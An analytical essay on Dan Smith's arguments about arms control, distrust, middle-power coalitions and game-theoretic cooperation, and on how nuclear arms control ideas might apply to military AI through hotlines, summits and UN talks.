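Smith does not say outright whether new technology creates distrust or existing distrust makes technology dangerous, but some of his evidence suggests that technology creates distrust. NATO has insisted for years that its missile defences in Europe are meant to stop attacks from outside the region, mainly from Iran, but Russia has never believed it. In 2008, after the United States had left the ABM Treaty and announced plans for defences in Eastern Europe, Russia first tested the missile at the centre of the dispute that helped to end the INF Treaty. Smith thinks it plausible that the defences influenced Russia's development of the missile, though he says that nobody can prove a direct connection.

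More of Smith's writing puts politics first. In 2019 he wrote that experts can set out what states could do about weapons in space, but that political relations will have to change before real progress is possible. In his account, accidental war also requires existing hostility and suspicion.

History mostly supports Smith. Reagan's missile defence plan alarmed Moscow in 1983, but the two sides signed the INF Treaty four years later, after relations had improved. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 but still signed a new strategic weapons agreement with Russia that year, and New START in 2010. Better American sensors do not alarm France, although it also depends on hidden submarines. When relations are bad, a new capability becomes threatening and makes those relations harder to repair.

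A rival explanation is that governments leave treaties that no longer serve their interests, with distrust playing a much smaller part. An analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2020) argued that Russia's policy was partly incompatible with arms control because Russia had not accepted its relative loss of power, and that both Moscow and Washington interpreted shared norms to suit themselves. Christopher Ford, a State Department official in the first Trump administration, was harsher. In *The Politics of Arms Control*, a speech on his website, New Paradigms Forum, he called the approach that parts of the arms control community had developed after the cold war "profoundly maladaptive" in an age of power competition. *Under the gun*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes distrust as partly a result of the breakdown of arms control, because states created it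 by carrying out their agreements selectively.

Interests explain the end of the old treaties better than distrust does. Russia thought the CFE caps had become unfair, and the INF Treaty bound two countries while China built the missiles it banned. Distrust better explains why nothing replaced them, since a government that suspects the other side of cheating will demand more verification than the other side wants to allow. Smith is also closer to an explanation based on interests than his language of mistrust suggests, because he writes that the great powers want freedom from inconvenient rules, which is an interest.

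### After New START

The treaty's final months fit both explanations. Moscow offered to keep the main limits in force for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the two main obstacles to an extension were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small. The second is an example of the 2N problem. The centre doubts that anyone can adapt cold war arms control to three nuclear peers.

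In SIPRI's 2026 Yearbook, Haggag, Smith's successor as director, describes the end of New START as the point where disruption became breakdown. He is as worried about the loss of information on nuclear forces as about the loss of limits on them. On-site inspections had stopped in March 2020 and never resumed, and data exchanges had stopped in 2023 after Russia suspended its participation. The treaty's expiry then removed the legal basis for restarting either. Haggag expects each side gradually to know less about the other's forces and to plan for the worst case, so the loss of the treaty, whatever caused it, creates distrust.

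Haggag also expected the breakdown to strain the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, most states renounce nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. In 2025 Smith had asked when the frustration of the states without nuclear weapons would reach breaking point. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the most basic principles. The parties could not agree even to restate their existing commitments, though their legal obligations remain unchanged.

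The three powers still talk to each other about nuclear risks. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, agreed on the need to reduce those risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Talks on risk reduction are to follow, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). There is less sign of agreement on limiting weapons. In October Kommersant had quoted Trump as saying that he was already negotiating with Russia and China about denuclearisation. But after the summit Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that there were no grounds to speak of a renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность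 продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). The three leaders may have been able to agree on risk reduction because measures against accidents do not require anyone to accept a warhead limit.

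## The case for cooperation and dialogue

Smith does not expect the great powers to repair the institutions they have weakened. In the last part of his 2025 Yearbook chapter, he advises the other governments, which he thinks have more to gain from agreed rules, to work together on one problem at a time. He makes an exception for cuts in nuclear arsenals, which he thinks the great powers have to agree among themselves.

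### Coalitions of small and medium powers

Smith's argument begins with problems that cross borders. In an essay published by SIPRI in October 2020, he used the example of money hidden in tax havens. After two large leaks of financial records, some governments passed laws to curb this, but money moves between jurisdictions much faster than investigators do. He thought that only a common legal framework would work, and that no country could deal with climate change, cyber espionage or disinformation alone either.

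Smith has given up on the great powers organising cooperation, and complains that their diplomacy involves "too much shouting and too little listening". Small and medium powers have a greater interest in an agreed order, presumably because governments that cannot get their way by threats or tariffs need rules to restrain those that can. Smith accepts that aligning with one great power will suit some of them, but thinks that many would have to sacrifice things they care about, such as action on climate change or the rule of law. He would rather they formed coalitions with like-minded governments for specific goals, with different members for each issue.

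The result might be what Smith calls a *multiplex* world order, a term he borrows from the international relations scholar Amitav Acharya and two co-authors. Acharya had in mind a cinema with several screens. A few strong states dominate a multipolar world, whereas in a multiplex world a state may have great influence over trade but very little over health or security, and the arrangements for these areas overlap.

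Smith calls cooperation of this kind "the new realism", in contrast to the older realism that treats international politics as a struggle for power. In *International stability and human security in 2023*, Smith (2024) disagreed with one of the older school's founders, Hans Morgenthau, who held that leaders should pursue the national interest, which he defined as power. Smith answered that a state's first interest is a natural environment that can support its people, and that no state can secure this by outdoing its rivals. By this argument, a selfish government with good judgement would cooperate. RUSI's *Navigating a More Dangerous World*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank, takes a similar view of what middle powers can achieve together.

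Realists accept that states can gain by cooperating, but they doubt that states will trust each other enough to do it, or will accept a deal that benefits a rival more. Some of Smith's own figures support these doubts. In 2022 governments agreed to set up a fund for damage caused by climate change, and by early 2024 they had committed about $661 million to it. Extreme weather attributed to climate change had cost an average of $143 billion a year over the two decades to 2019.

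Smith's case would also be stronger with an example of a coalition that succeeded without the great powers. In 2020 he pointed to the Iran nuclear deal, which the European Union (EU), China and Russia kept supporting after the United States left. That coalition included two great powers but could not save the deal because it could not offset American sanctions. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a better example. Canada and other governments negotiated it outside the usual UN forum, and more than 160 states joined, though China, Russia and the United States did not. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty because Russia is not bound by it and they fear a Russian attack.

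### Consensus rules and the climate example

Many global institutions act only when every member agrees. Smith objects that this gives too much power to the states that hold out, and he considers it one of the main reasons for the lack of progress on climate change, biodiversity and plastic pollution. On climate change, he thinks governments can safely drop the requirement for unanimity. If China and the EU agreed to cut their emissions radically, he writes, others would join them and keeping warming below 2°C would start to look realistic.

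The first step is sound, since each tonne of carbon dioxide that China does not emit slows warming whether or not other countries sign an agreement. The second is a hope, because other countries might follow, especially if clean technology became cheaper, or they might benefit from the cuts and carry on as before. China and the EU produce a little over a third of the world's greenhouse gases, so if they halved their emissions and nobody followed, the total would fall by less than a fifth.

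The example also depends on a great power. In 2024 Smith said climate negotiations could succeed only if China and the United States could work together. A year later, with Trump back in office and American climate policy in reverse, Smith replaced the United States with the EU in his argument but still treated China as indispensable.

Dropping consensus works less well for weapons than for emissions. In 2017, 122 governments voted at the UN for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part and none has joined since, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. Any country's emissions cuts contribute to the total reduction, but a government sizes its arsenal against those of its rivals and will rarely reduce it alone. Smith says that consensus is dispensable on some issues, but he does not include arms control among them.

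### Axelrod's game and the problem of hidden software

Smith supports the new realism with a footnote to *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, but does not explain the book's argument. Axelrod asked how selfish players could come to cooperate when no authority forces them to. He used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always scores more by cheating, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Two rational players therefore end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

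Repetition can change this. Axelrod ran computer tournaments between strategies submitted by specialists. The winner, *tit-for-tat*, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one, which combines how likely that round is with how much the player cares about it.

Against tit-for-tat, a player who cheats once and then cooperates gets 5 points now and 0 in the next round, when the partner retaliates. Cooperating in both rounds is worth 3 + 3*w*, where *w* is the weight given to the next round relative to the current one. Cheating once therefore brings no gain when 3 + 3*w* is at least 5, or *w* is at least 2/3. A weight of 1/2 is enough to deter permanent cheating, which earns only 1 point a round after the first. Tit-for-tat is thus stable when *w* is 2/3 or more. Smith made a similar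 point in 2020, when he wrote that cooperation depends on confidence in how partners will act in the future.

The model assumes that each player can see what the other has done. Treaties on missile silos came close to this, because satellites could photograph the silos. Suppose the partner notices cheating only with probability *q*. The cheat still gains 2 points now, but the expected loss in the next round falls from 3*w* to 3*qw*, so *w* must be at least 2/(3*q*) to deter cheating. If the partner detects nine violations in ten, the required weight rises to about 0.74. If the partner detects fewer than two in three, *w* would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so tit-for-tat cannot deter cheating however much both sides care about the future.

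A promise about military software could easily fall below that line, because the owner can alter or hide the software. Rakotoarimanga (2026) points out in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that the inspections and missile flight data that earlier treaties relied on are increasingly ill suited to monitoring AI in command systems.

Harsher punishment could make up for poor detection. If one proven violation ended cooperation for good, even a small chance of discovery might deter a patient government. But harsh punishment is dangerous when an accusation is wrong. Under tit-for-tat, a single false alarm sets off alternating retaliation, which cuts each side's average from 3 points a round to 2.5 until something breaks the cycle. Under the harsher rule, the same mistake leaves each side with 1 point a round for ever. The long quarrel over compliance with the INF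 Treaty suggests how hard it is to clear up an accusation, even one about physical objects such as missiles and launchers.

Axelrod's game is also limited as support for Smith's argument because it has only two players. In a large coalition, a member that stops cooperating to punish one cheat also punishes everyone who kept the rules. The game therefore supports bargains between two rivals better than it supports the coalitions of small and medium powers that Smith prefers.

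### Two tracks for nuclear weapons

Smith concedes that his coalitions are unlikely to restart nuclear arms reduction, which "can only happen if the three great powers agree on it". He suggests two ways to bring that about.

The first is to take President Trump's calls for denuclearisation talks seriously. Smith thought in early 2025 that Trump might fail, might not mean it, or might mean it only on terms Beijing and Moscow could never accept, but he would not rule out that the offer was genuine. That was reasonable, since testing the offer had little downside. By the end of 2026 it had led to an agreement to discuss nuclear risks, but there was no sign of a limit on warheads.

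Smith told Lilienström in 2019 that a treaty including China would probably push American and Russian numbers down, because it was hard to see why China would otherwise sign. He is probably right that China would require such cuts, but Washington has shown no wish to make them.

Smith's other track is public understanding. He argues that the nuclear threat has receded from public awareness since the cold war, and that people who grew up afterwards had good reason to worry about it less. He wants a new general understanding that nuclear weapons do not provide security, and more arms control training for diplomats. This could make small steps possible, such as hotlines, more openness about forces, and informal understandings. He also mentions no-first-use pledges, in which a state promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and nuclear-weapon-free zones. The zones are the only one of these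 steps that states without nuclear weapons can start themselves, as Latin American governments did in 1967.

Smith hopes that an informed public will help press the great powers to make further reductions. He was trying to do something similar at CND in the 1970s, but it may not work. The survey experiments in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* suggest that a higher civilian death toll does little by itself to reduce support for a nuclear strike, so information about the scale of the harm may change few minds. Public opinion also has much less influence in Beijing and Moscow than in Washington, so even a successful campaign would mostly put pressure on Washington, when all three governments have to agree.

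Smith values dialogue even when it does not resolve a disagreement. He told Lilienström that peace means states and people can pursue their disagreements without damaging one another or anybody else. In a press release for the launch of SIPRI's 2024 Yearbook, reposted by Security Risks, he said that it was time for the great powers to step back and reflect, "Preferably together". In August 2025, at the end of his time as director, he moderated a roundtable in Stockholm on the Korean Peninsula, which according to SIPRI covered ways to reduce the risk of escalation and the importance of sustained dialogue with North Korea. According to his Doha Forum biography, he still helps facilitate dialogue between contending parties.

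### From nuclear weapons to AI

Smith has proposed little for AI. His clearest proposal, which he described to DW, is a red line against letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. The 2025 chapter also warns against careless adoption and suggests that AI could help to monitor treaties, but its recommendations do not mention AI. SIPRI's longer study of the subject, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), came out after he left. Applying his coalitions, hotlines and transparency measures to AI is therefore an inference from what he wrote about climate and nuclear weapons.

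The coalitions are the hardest part to transfer to AI. A climate agreement can leave out many countries and still cover a large share of emissions, but an AI agreement without the United States and China would miss most of the leading developers. Those developers are also companies, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, describe the leading AI laboratories as able to alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations.

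McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, explains where the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails. Governments closely guard nuclear weapons, which are hard to copy well, while private industry leads in AI, and others can reproduce much of the technology once the first developer has paid for the research. AI also affects all of society, so governments would struggle even to agree on which dangers to tackle first.

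McNamara still finds parts of the nuclear experience useful. Governments could track the chips that companies use to train AI, much as they track uranium and plutonium. One power could also make a voluntary concession and keep trying to persuade the others to match it, a cold war idea known as Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction. McNamara thinks the EU is most likely to go first, because it cares less about military advantage and is behind in the race. This is the closest equivalent to Smith's hope that smaller powers can lead. But a concession from a competitor that is behind would give Washington and Beijing little reason to slow down.

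Some analysts reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power. The case against limits is strongest if one side would obey them and the other would cheat undetected, a weakness that Axelrod's game also has when software is hidden.

Perry World House is more hopeful, and suggests that rivals may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear questions or other uses of AI. Worry about AI has created diplomatic momentum that traditional arms control lacks. The centre accepts that the technology changes quickly but argues that armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement made now would cover capabilities that remain unsettled for years rather than months. Company involvement may even help, because companies' testing practices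 are already partly public and so are easier to refer to in an agreement than a secret government programme.

The point about slow adoption holds for large systems such as early warning networks, but less well for chatbots, which a single analyst can start using overnight. That kind of use produced the mistaken intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026.

### China, the United States and the AI hotline

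In November 2024, before Smith spoke to DW, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is in effect Smith's red line. This supports his view that leaders could agree on the principle. But they announced no means of checking compliance, and Russia was not a party. Perry World House observes that governments have fairly easily disavowed machines that launch weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. The Lima agreement also leaves open what information or advice software may provide to the people who decide.

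More detailed talks had gone badly that May in Geneva. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on technology. In his 2024 chapter, Smith had hoped that cooperation on one issue might create a "habit of cooperation" that spreads to others. He noted that the Chinese government tended to think political disputes had to be resolved first, a view that fits the Geneva talks better than his hope does.

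In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that both governments send senior officials and technical experts to exchange good practice on shared risks such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. They would leave disputes such as export controls off the agenda, and they do not want an agreement modelled on arms control. Their approach is as selective as anything Smith has recommended, though it involves the two states he thought least able to cooperate.

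Trump and Xi went further at their Washington summit on 24 September 2026. According to SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), the meeting gave priority to a hotline for reporting AI incidents and set a November deadline for technical talks. Trade officials and company executives played a larger part than at the Biden–Xi summits, which foreign ministry and State Department officials had dominated. Xi flew straight to Washington even though the UN General Assembly was meeting in New York, and SIPRI's researchers took this as a sign of how much he valued direct talks.

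The summit supports Smith's faith in dialogue and hotlines. It also counts against his belief that the great powers cannot cooperate in this way, since they arranged the summit themselves, without a coalition or the UN.

A hotline helps only if the other side answers. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the Beijing–Washington line went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after a mid-air collision near Hainan. A separate line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which would make it useless in a fast-moving crisis. The governments also had no shared definition of an AI incident. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular meetings to agree on definitions and notification procedures, exchange information and review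 incidents. Such routine contact might help more than the hotline itself, because officials would already know whom to call and what counted as an emergency.

### The military AI summits

The closest thing to one of Smith's coalitions in this field is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in the Netherlands in 2023. China and the United States both endorsed the first summit's call to action, but China declined to endorse the next document, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country endorsed the outcome, nor did most of the other governments present. Participating states can continue without the great powers, as Smith advises, and develop common standards for their own forces, but they cannot limit the two armed forces whose use of AI matters most to the nuclear balance.

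The UN offers wider membership, but progress there is slow. On 30 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution that provides for talks on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. According to SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), states have yet to agree, at the UN or in the REAIM process, on what they want military AI policy to achieve.

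Companies complicate both efforts. The A Coruña document urges governments to work more closely with industry to put principles into practice, and many states also want to draw on companies' technical knowledge in the UN talks. Governments insist that the decisions belong to them alone. SIPRI's researchers reply that formal control does not guarantee independent judgement, because officials who cannot assess what a company tells them may adopt its preferences. Small and medium powers are especially exposed to this risk because few have enough experts of their own to check companies' claims.
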